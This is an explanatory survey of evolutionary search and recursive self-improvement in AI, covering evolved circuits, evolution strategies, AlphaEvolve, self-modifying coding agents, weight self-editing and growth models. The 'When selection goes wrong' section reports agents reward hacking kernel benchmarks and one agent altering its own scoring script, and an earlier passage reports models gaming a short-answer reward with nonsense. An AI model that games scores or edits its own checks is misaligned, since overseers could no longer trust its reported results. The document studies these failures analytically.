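None of the first 50 circuits could do anything useful. The output began to respond to the tone by generation 650, and the last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on the five-second tests. The run included about 250,000 tests in a space of about 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

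Only 32 of the 100 cells affected the circuit's performance. Some of those had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They probably acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects on their neighbours. Engineers normally rule out such effects, because they can only design a large circuit if they can understand its parts separately. The evolutionary search didn't depend on that understanding, so it could use any physical behaviour of the silicon. Thompson thought a human designer would need much more silicon for the same task, but he didn't test a human-designed circuit for comparison.

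The circuit was also fragile. It worked across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved but made occasional errors outside that range. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. Thompson suggested testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that only robust circuits would score well.

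Thompson worked on another project while the search ran, but designing the score had taken skill. An earlier version checked only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1, and it failed because small improvements did not raise the score. Even the finer score had to be calibrated. Otherwise, circuits that simply passed the input through to the output would have scored high enough to trap the search.

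### NASA's antenna

A simulator can replace physical tests if it is accurate enough. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes antennas evolved for three small satellites. Each antenna had to fit in a space about 15 centimetres across, work at two frequencies and cover a wide range of directions.

The team decided that the antenna would have four identical wire arms, so the search had to design only one. One version used a population of 200 candidates, each a short program of commands such as "go forward one centimetre" and "turn 30 degrees", and allowed the arms to branch. Standard simulation software predicted each antenna's performance, and the score combined how much signal the antenna reflected with how strongly it transmitted in the required directions. To avoid fragile designs, the search tested each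 antenna several times with small random errors in its angles and wire thickness, and counted only the worst result.

The best branching antenna met all the performance requirements. It had an irregular, organic-looking shape that the team thought expert designers would probably not have produced. A contractor's conventional antenna did not strictly meet the required signal pattern, but the mission's managers accepted it. The evolved antenna needed less supporting circuitry but was slightly harder to make by hand. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, NASA changed the requirements during testing, and the team could adapt with minimal changes to the algorithms. The satellites launched in March 2006.

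The evolved antenna took three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the conventional one. A simulator can test antenna designs far faster than people can build them, but the project took only 40 percent less work because people still had to set up the search and then build and test the antenna.

### Random changes against gradients

Neither project compared evolution with a method that used gradients. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper by Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI, made that comparison. In each round of an evolution strategy, a computer makes many copies of a neural network, adds random noise to each copy's parameters and scores them all. It then moves the original network's parameters towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly.

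The evolution strategy was compared with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error and adjusts its parameters with estimated gradients. On 51 Atari video games, the evolution strategy did better than the published results of a leading reinforcement learning method on 23 games and worse on 28. It played about three times as much of each game but used roughly the same amount of computing, since it didn't need backpropagation. On six simulated robot tasks, it needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as much experience to match a gradient method. Those networks had thousands of parameters, so the dimension penalty for random search could have been a factor of thousands.

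The penalty was small partly because reinforcement learning had no exact gradient either. No one can run backpropagation through a video game whose inner workings are hidden, so reinforcement learning tries random actions and estimates from the results which ones helped. In a long game, thousands of random actions affect the final score, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. An evolution strategy adds its randomness once, before the game starts, so a longer game doesn't make its estimate noisier. The theoretical penalty assumes a comparison with the exact gradient, but the experiment compared two noisy estimates.

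Random changes were also easy to test in parallel. Each processor had access to the random numbers the others were using, so it had to send only a score. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and in 10 minutes on 80 such machines.

### Fine-tuning language models with noise

Few people expected this to work for language models, which have billions of parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 random variants per round. Earlier work on far smaller networks had often used 10,000 or more. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

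The table shows the percentage of problems that four of the models solved before training, and after training with either an evolution strategy or one of two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
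| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Every method had the same number of trial answers. In most cases, the evolution strategy needed less than a fifth of them to match reinforcement learning's results. Qiu and colleagues also tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model, but used the same settings for every evolution run. However, Countdown is one narrow task, and earlier researchers had found that reinforcement learning gave uneven results on it.

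Dailey and colleagues later worked out why 30 variants can be enough. In a space of 7 billion dimensions, a random change is almost entirely irrelevant to the task. The average of 30 such changes moves the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. A larger population would reduce the irrelevant movement without increasing the useful movement. The model improves anyway because moving in most directions hardly affects its performance. In their tests on small Sudoku puzzles, the gain per round rose with the population and levelled off at about 30.

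They also found that this process differs from natural selection. The model improved more slowly when the program moved it only towards the best of the 30 variants than when all 30 contributed to the average. Smaller random changes produced more variants that beat their parent, but progress was slower because the differences in score were too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

Researchers disagree about how dependable the method is. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" at the scale of language models, because most of each update is irrelevant to the task, and recommends searching a much smaller space. Dailey and colleagues agree that most of the update is irrelevant but find that the irrelevant part does little harm on the tasks they tested. The size of the model matters too. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026),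 a model with 0.5 billion parameters got worse late in training with 8 or 16 variants per round but kept improving with 32 or 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the choice between 16 and 64 variants per round made much less difference.

The minimum population also depends on how variants are scored. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that when a score has only a few possible values, most variants in a small population may tie, which leaves nothing to learn from. A common way of rescaling the scores makes this worse. With only two variants, it turns any difference into +1 and −1, so a large improvement counts the same as a trivial one.

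### Why large models are easy to improve

*Neural Thickets* reports that even random guessing can improve a large language model. The method generated up to 5,000 random variants of a model, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. With the same amount of training compute, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. Part of the gain came from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning, and running 50 models takes 50 times as much computing as running one.

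The share of random variants that improved a model rose steadily with the model's size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. A simpler experiment with small networks suggests that broad training is the cause. Networks trained to continue many kinds of curve had useful variants nearby, while untrained networks had almost none. Random search worked because gradient training had already put the model in a region full of good solutions. The fine-tuning results are therefore weak evidence that random changes could have produced the model in the first place.

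Training a model from scratch by random changes is possible, but it takes far larger populations. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* describes a language model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, which makes ordinary gradient training difficult. The researchers trained it with up to 1,048,576 variants per round. To reduce the computation, they built each random change to a table of parameters from two narrow tables of random numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and columns then needs as few as 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. At large population sizes, this made training billion-parameter models about 100 times as fast.

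The model's error in predicting text was 3.40 bits per byte, slightly lower than the 3.58 of a conventional model trained with gradients. But the two models had different designs, and the conventional one used a basic form of gradient training that developers rarely choose for language models. The result shows that training without gradients can work, but not how much extra computing it needs.

### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

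Random changes do much worse on program code, as Yampolskiy argued. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) replace random edits with proposals from a language model trained on a lot of working code.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describe AlphaEvolve's procedure:

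1. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program and writes an evaluator, a program that scores candidates automatically.
2. The system picks some of the better programs from its store and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs the new program, and the evaluator checks and scores it.
5. Correct programs with high scores go into the store, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

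A store that kept only the highest scorers might soon fill with near copies of one idea. The system therefore divides programs into separate groups, called islands, or keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. This gives weaker but unusual programs time to improve.

FunSearch follows the same cycle on a smaller scale, changing one short function inside a human-written program. It typically needs millions of proposals from a fairly small model. AlphaEvolve can edit whole files of code, and its developers say that thousands of proposals from stronger models are usually enough. This suggests that better proposals greatly reduce the number of trials needed, although the two systems mostly worked on different problems.

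### Results in mathematics and computing

FunSearch's best-known result is on the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points until FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512.

DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Other researchers have since used AlphaEvolve to prove new results about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain optimization problems. An open successor, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results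 on 5 of 9 benchmark problems, so the approach doesn't depend on Google's software.

AlphaEvolve has also improved parts of the computing system it runs on. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and low-level code among AlphaEvolve's uses. DeepMind reported that a new scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up a routine used in training Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 23 percent on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The work took days instead of the months engineers would have needed.

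AlphaEvolve gets its proposals from Gemini models, so this is a case of an AI system speeding up the development of its own successors. But the effect is small. Judging from the figures, the routine took up only about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. If each new model cut training time by another 1 percent, halving it would take 69 models.

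### What the loop adds

DeepMind ran ablations on AlphaEvolve, removing one part at a time to test which ones matter. The test problems were finding faster ways to multiply tables of numbers and finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In one ablation, the language model received the same starting program every time, so it couldn't build on earlier successes. Others removed the background information from the prompt or used only a small language model. Each change made the results worse, so both the model and the evolutionary loop seem to contribute, at least on those problems.

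Independent comparisons suggest that the loop contributes much less. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares purpose-built systems with two basic methods. One samples many separate programs from a language model and picks the best. The other generates a batch of programs, then prompts the model for another batch using some of those that ran successfully. With equal budgets, at least one of the two methods matched or beat the purpose-built system in every setting. Changing the search space, for example by describing the problem differently, improved results more than using a more sophisticated search method did.

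*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) likewise finds that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An evolutionary run may call the model tens of thousands of times, and its prompts contain earlier programs, so two methods that test the same number of programs can use very different numbers of tokens. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) therefore gives every method 600,000 tokens per problem and counts everything the model writes, including its reasoning and notes.

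These findings can fit with DeepMind's ablations if problems differ in how many separate steps they require. Suppose a solution needs two improvements, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of finding each. Independent attempts must find both at once, which takes 100 attempts on average, while a search that keeps the first improvement needs 20. If the solution needs six such improvements, the averages are a million and 60. But a model strong enough to find all six at once would gain little from evolutionary search. If this explanation is right, evolutionary search helps most on problems slightly too hard for the model to solve in one attempt, and those problems will get harder as models improve. No one has yet tested this across a wide range of problems.

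### How random the changes still are

Thompson's changes were as blind as genetic mutations. In an evolution strategy, the individual changes are still blind, but averaging them, weighted by their scores, estimates the gradient, so the resulting update is informed. AlphaEvolve's language model makes informed proposals from the start. Chance still plays a part, since the same prompt can produce different code each time, and that variety is useful because nobody knows which proposal will work.

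In Campbell's terms, the proposals are guided but unjustified until the evaluator tests them. Some newer systems guide them further by passing on lessons as well as code. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* describes FlashEvolve, a system that sometimes abandons its earlier programs and starts again, keeping only notes of up to 200 words on what it has tried. Genes can't transmit a record of failed designs in this way.

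### Why speed depends on the score

These searches are fast only because a machine can score each attempt quickly. Thompson's 250,000 tests took about two weeks at five seconds each. If each had taken a day, they would have taken 685 years. A language model reduces the number of tests but can't make each test faster, so a problem with slow tests stays slow to solve even with many good proposals.

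The score must also be reliable, because a fast search finds flaws in the scoring as efficiently as it finds good designs. Suppose one program in 10,000 earns a high score by exploiting a mistake in the evaluator. An engineer who tries ten programs will almost certainly not find one, but a search that tries a million will find about 100, and selection will favour them. Something similar happened when Qiu and colleagues rewarded a language model for short answers. Some models trained with GRPO learned to give nonsense symbols instead of words. Models trained with an evolution strategy didn't, but this was one test with one model.

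Writing a good evaluator can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals and scores, because they discovered some hidden constraints only when they saw its output. An evaluator is easiest to write when the goal is already precise. For example, a computer can count the points in a cap set and check that no three lie on a line, or time a routine and compare its output with the correct one. A new idea for training AI models is much harder to score, because a short test on a small model may not predict how well the idea works on a large one, and a full test can take months.

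## Experiments with systems that modify themselves

AlphaEvolve improves the programs people give it, but its own search procedure stays fixed (*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, 2026). Compounding would be stronger if the search procedure also improved. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite all of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements.

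### From proof to testing

A Gödel machine works on its task while part of it searches for proofs about its own code. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by how likely each one is. If the proof's assumptions are true, every rewrite does increase expected utility. But *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that no workable version existed until language models became good enough to edit programs, and the versions people then built replaced the proof with something weaker.

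The proof requirement rules out nearly every change an engineer would want to make. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI system that writes code. Even a tool that looks certain to help may confuse a system whose language model learned to work differently. To prove that the tool helps, someone would have to predict how a model with billions of parameters will behave on tasks nobody has written yet, and no one knows how to do that.

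A system can instead try each change and measure the result. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an early program of this kind, the Self-Taught Optimizer, which prompts a language model for several better versions of its own code and keeps the one with the highest score. However, testing doesn't guarantee that the chosen version is better. If a new version solves 30 of 60 problems and the old one solved 27, the change may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance.

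### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. Because the agent is itself code, it can edit itself. The language model stays the same throughout, and only the program around it, called the harness, changes.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are most likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then tries ten programming problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and tries 50 more. The strongest agents try 200 in total.

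Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 rounds in about two weeks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The share of problems solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. One useful change was an editing tool that could replace a few lines instead of a whole file. Another made the agent try a problem several times and pick the best attempt.

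Some of these gains carried over to a different benchmark and a newer language model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 percent of the Polyglot problems, nearly as many as the agent that had evolved on them. With a newer language model, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 19 percent for the original agent using the same model. The agent from the Polyglot run solved only 24.5 percent of the SWE-bench problems.

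Two controls each removed one part of the system. Without self-modification, the original agent made all the changes, even after it had produced better agents. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. Without the archive, each round built on the latest version that still worked, so one bad change made every later round harder. The full system outperformed both controls.

The archive helps the search get past drops in performance, because an agent that is worse than its parent can still have excellent descendants. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

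The control without self-modification is good evidence that a system's changes to itself can make it better at finding further changes. But the original agent had only two basic tools, and its editor could only view or replace whole files. A proper editor helps with all later edits, including the agent's edits to itself, though that gain can happen only once. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive also stayed fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, later systems such as Hyperagents let the agent rewrite the procedure for modifying itself too.

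### Better systems, better improvers and faster improvement

A November 2026 survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), *What Improves, Who Drives It*, describes a round of improvement with a short formula:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Φₖ)

Xₖ is version k of whatever is changing, and Φₖ is the feedback on how well it works. Iₖ is the improver, the process that proposes, tests and selects changes. The formula helps to separate three results that are easy to confuse:

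- **A better system:** version k + 1 scores higher than version k.
- **A better improver:** from the same starting version and with the same budget, the new improver produces a larger gain than the old one.
- **Accelerating improvement:** each round brings a larger gain than the one before, or takes less time.

An agent can become better at fixing software without becoming better at designing agents. An agent that does get better at designing agents can still make smaller gains each round if the remaining improvements are harder to find. Suppose an agent's score rises from 50 percent to 60, then 65, then 67. The agent improves by less each round, but the scores don't show whether its ability to design agents has changed.

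Liu and colleagues sort research by what changes and where the feedback comes from. The change may be to a single answer, the language model, the harness, the agent's surroundings or the improver. Feedback may come from people, test results or the judgement of AI models, and some systems also revise how they produce that feedback. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the harness and uses test results as feedback.

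### A research agent that rewrites research agents

AIDE², built by Weco AI, also changes the harness and uses test results, but its agents do AI research instead of fixing software. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent has a fixed budget for improving a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and checks whether the new version gets better results for the same money. The research agent sees only a public score, while a separate private score determines which rewrites are kept.

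In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, the last of them in round 85. The private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four sets of tasks not used in selection, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. However, the version from round 47, two rewrites earlier, did better than the final one on two of the four sets.

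The engineers' agent ran the outer loop throughout this run, so the improved agents did none of the improving. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate "ignition test" to see whether an improved agent was also better at making improvements. They started from the round-47 agent and continued for 50 rounds, with either that agent or the engineers' agent running the outer loop. After three runs of each, the average score was 0.780 with the round-47 agent running the loop and 0.782 with the engineers' agent.

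The round-47 agent came close to its final score after about 20 rounds, while the engineers' agent needed about 40. Each agent had only three runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and further runs would have been too expensive. If the difference is real, it suggests that the round-47 agent is the better improver. But its score barely rose over the last 30 rounds, so its gains seem to have levelled off.

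This is consistent with the Darwin Gödel Machine result because the two studies used very different baselines. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared their evolved agents with a deliberately simple starting agent, whereas Srikanth and colleagues used the product of two years of engineering. AIDE² reached the engineers' level as a researcher, and perhaps as an improver, but the test didn't show that it surpassed that level.

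### Choosing changes without test scores

Testing every new agent on dozens of problems is slow, so Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to do without it in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. Their system, ELITE, also changes the harness, but its feedback comes mainly from a language model that reads code. In each of ten generations, the model suggests seven changes and makes each one in a separate copy of the agent. It then compares the seven programs, selects parts likely to work well together and combines them in a new agent. Automatic checks reject agents that don't run properly, but benchmark results don't influence the choice.

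The table shows the percentage of problems solved by agents using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs for each self-improving system. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which is related to the Darwin Gödel Machine, judges an agent by how well its descendants perform.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
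| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The two Gödel machines selected agents on the same 60 SWE-bench Pro problems that appear in the table, and their gains almost disappeared on the other two benchmarks. ELITE's gains also shrank but remained substantial. Each run took about five hours with ELITE, compared with 43 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 16 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

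Zhang, Hu and colleagues had found much better transfer for the Darwin Gödel Machine. This may be because their starting agent was so basic that most improvements to it were useful everywhere. Ren and colleagues also found some transfer for both Gödel machines when they used another language model, although they ran each only once.

ELITE's progress slowed sharply in the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely. The first accepted change raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60 to 81.7 percent. The next four added five points in total, and the score fell twice along the way. Scores near 100 percent have less room to rise, so the share of failures removed is a fairer measure. The first change removed 54 percent of the failures, and the next four removed 27 percent of those that remained. The slowdown wasn't universal. An established agent using Claude Opus 5.5 started at 71.7 percent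 and reached 73.3 after one accepted change, 80.0 after three and 83.3 after six.

ELITE still needed its automatic checks, because without them the average scores on all three benchmarks ended below those of the starting agent. Reading code can replace much of the testing, but some changes that look sensible in the code produce an agent that barely works.

### A model that edits its own weights

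A better harness can only make better use of the language model inside it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a 27-billion-parameter model change its own parameters, or weights. The model could study its graded answers to mathematics problems, write short programs that altered its weights, and compare the edited version with the original. The researchers blocked gradient training, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning and experiment.

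In eight sessions, the model withdrew its edits five times and submitted them three times. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. It added the same amount to one setting in every layer of a certain type. Fewer answers then ran past the length limit, which probably explains much of the gain. In an earlier session with a tighter limit, about 80 percent of the practice answers had run out of space, but 96 percent of those that finished were correct.

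Each submitted edit raised accuracy, but the edits did not build on one another because every session started from the original weights. The experiment therefore consisted of eight separate attempts at one round of improvement. It can't show whether a model that has improved its weights becomes better at improving them again, or whether such gains level off.

Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows in one of its tables of weights with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the faulty table and capped the extreme values. This brought the copy back to 33 percent accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with 58.5 percent for the original. The repair also restored most of the copy's accuracy on images, although the model had tested it only on text. Repairing a known kind of damage is easier than adding a new ability,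 because a solution is known to exist.

Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The one with two billion parameters made no edits, while those with four and nine billion added random noise to their own weights and stopped working. The nine-billion-parameter model submitted its edit anyway, and its accuracy fell from 47.5 percent to zero. This kind of self-modification may require a certain level of ability, but one family of models and a handful of sessions are too little evidence to determine that level.

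### What checking costs

An improvement also has to be worth the resources used to find it. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) uses "tax" to mean the tokens a system uses to improve itself rather than to do its tasks. The paper compares six methods on a sequence of 105 software tasks and another of 89 command-line tasks, using two language models. The methods could learn from tasks they had finished, but only the first attempt at each task counted, so the scores measure performance on new tasks.

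The learning method that used the fewest tokens changed only the agent's memory. After every four tasks, the model revised a short set of notes about its failures and used them on later tasks, without testing whether they helped. Three other methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, produced new versions of the harness or of reusable instructions and tested them on earlier tasks. The note-taking method did at least as well as all three in every comparison and used 66 to 71 percent fewer tokens on average. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, it raised accuracy by 4.7 points and used 3.6 percent more tokens. Each score covers a whole sequence of tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gains levelled off during it.

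Checking made up 75 to 94 percent of what the three expensive methods spent on improvement. Between a quarter and a half of their spending on improvement went on versions that no later task used. Checking's share also matters for compounding, because if checking takes 80 percent of the budget, an AI system that could think up and write new versions for free would reduce the total by only a fifth.

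The differences in accuracy were often tiny. On the command-line tasks with a DeepSeek model, the notes method solved 70 of 89 and Meta-Harness solved 69, but the notes method used 215 million tokens while Meta-Harness used 763 million.

Short task sequences, however, favour methods that use few tokens to find improvements, because there are few later tasks on which to make up a larger outlay. In the same comparison, Meta-Harness used about 30 million fewer tokens than the notes method on the tasks themselves. If the search could then stop and the saving continued, Meta-Harness would have the lower total token use after about 1,700 tasks. A company whose agents handle millions of similar tasks would easily save more tokens than the search used.

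### When selection goes wrong

More checking doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents for reward hacking using kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. The agents tried to make kernels run faster in isolation, and the researchers then checked how much of the speed-up remained when the kernels were used in programs that train models. The starting agent hacked the score in 55 percent of 38 cases, the final agent in 32 percent and the engineers' agent in 39 percent.

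The rate fell even though nobody had selected for it. The private scores may have helped, because tricks that worked only on the public score would not have helped a rewrite get kept. The final agent's instructions also included a reminder that hidden tests would determine the result. The agent also repaired a faulty scoring script that failed completely whenever a single test case failed. The repair was harmless, but it means an agent's code could alter the test used to decide whether to keep it.

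Selection also favors rewrites that score well by chance. Suppose that 99 rewrites are all as good as the original, but each measured score has a typical random error of 0.01. The best of them will still appear to be about 0.025 better, and the system will build on it as if it were an improvement. Testing on new tasks is the best protection against this. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes another system that edits its own weights. That system accepts a change only if it passes a fixed outside test on problems the editing model never sees. The test is meant to guard against drift, which can occur when models train themselves repeatedly.

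Such protection requires a trustworthy test. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69 percent improve against a fixed target that a machine can check, such as a set of software tests or a list of correct answers. The successes of these systems are therefore weak evidence about research where nobody can write down the correct answer.

### Judging research that has no score

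Proposals for AI safety research may concern dangers from systems that don't exist yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell which proposals are better. Ten safety researchers rated proposals that a language model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher rated the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident in both ratings.

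The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as that researcher 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the researcher 77 percent of the time. The other models did no better than chance. Some changed their preferences considerably when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

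Baig and colleagues tested models released between October 2025 and August 2026, and apart from Fable 5 the newer ones had no clear advantage over the older ones. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so small differences between models mean little. But newer models are clearly better at mathematics and programming, and there is little sign of similar progress on this test.

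The test measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would succeed, and researchers often disagree. Before the discussions and the filtering for confidence, their ratings matched those of colleagues only 53 percent of the time. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the models used few tokens and had no web search. Both the researchers and the models might do better with more effort. Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer, but most of the other models' scores did not improve.

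A simple calculation shows how much a weak judge would slow self-improvement. Suppose that in each round a judge picks between two changes, one that takes the system a step forward and one that takes it a step back. In ten rounds, a perfect judge gains ten steps. A judge that is right 77 percent of the time gains 5.4 steps on average, and one that is right 60 percent of the time gains two. The 60 percent judge needs five times as many rounds as the perfect one to make the same progress. That may be practical when a round takes minutes, but not when carrying out each proposal takes months.

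## Growth models: when improvement compounds and when it fades

A judge who picks between two changes in each round gains as much, on average, in the second ten rounds as in the first, because earlier steps don't affect later ones. Growth models describe what happens when earlier steps do affect later ones. Each model is an equation for how fast AI improves at a given level of ability, and solving it shows whether progress speeds up, holds steady or fades.

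### The basic equation

The simplest version is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A measures how good AI systems are, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(r − 1). If r is 1, the growth rate is always k. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and if r is above 1, it rises with A. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

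The table shows three cases in which A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 50 percent a year.

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 148 | none |

With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the last, and all the doublings together take only four years. A becomes infinite at that point, so the equation has no value for year ten. With r at 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last. A still eventually passes any level you choose, but its growth rate falls from 50 percent a year to 14 percent by year ten.

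After the first year, the three curves differ by less than 15 percent, so anyone with only a year of rough measurements would have trouble telling which curve AI was on.

Economists often assume that growth follows a power of A. Under that assumption, whenever progress speeds up, A reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord, points out that this excludes an intermediate case. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, progress speeds up forever, but A never reaches infinity. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one benefits slightly from having more colleagues. The choice of equation therefore partly determines whether a model predicts that A will reach infinity.

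### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The basic equation doesn't explain where r comes from. Most recent models take it from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive they are. λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 percent, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. β (beta), which is above zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.3 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by 19 percent each time A doubles.

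With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so A's growth rate falls over time. To keep that rate steady, the number of researchers has to grow β/λ times as fast as A, or half as fast with these figures.

AI could supply those researchers. Let A now stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research work. If C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, the total workforce is L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

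dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent r is therefore 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Each gain in efficiency speeds up research by enlarging the workforce, but also slows it down by using up some of the easier ideas. Progress compounds if the first effect is stronger. The table shows what happens when λ is 0.6.

| β | 1 + λ − β | λ/β | Time for the next doubling |
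|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2 | 19 percent less |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | the same |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 52 percent more |

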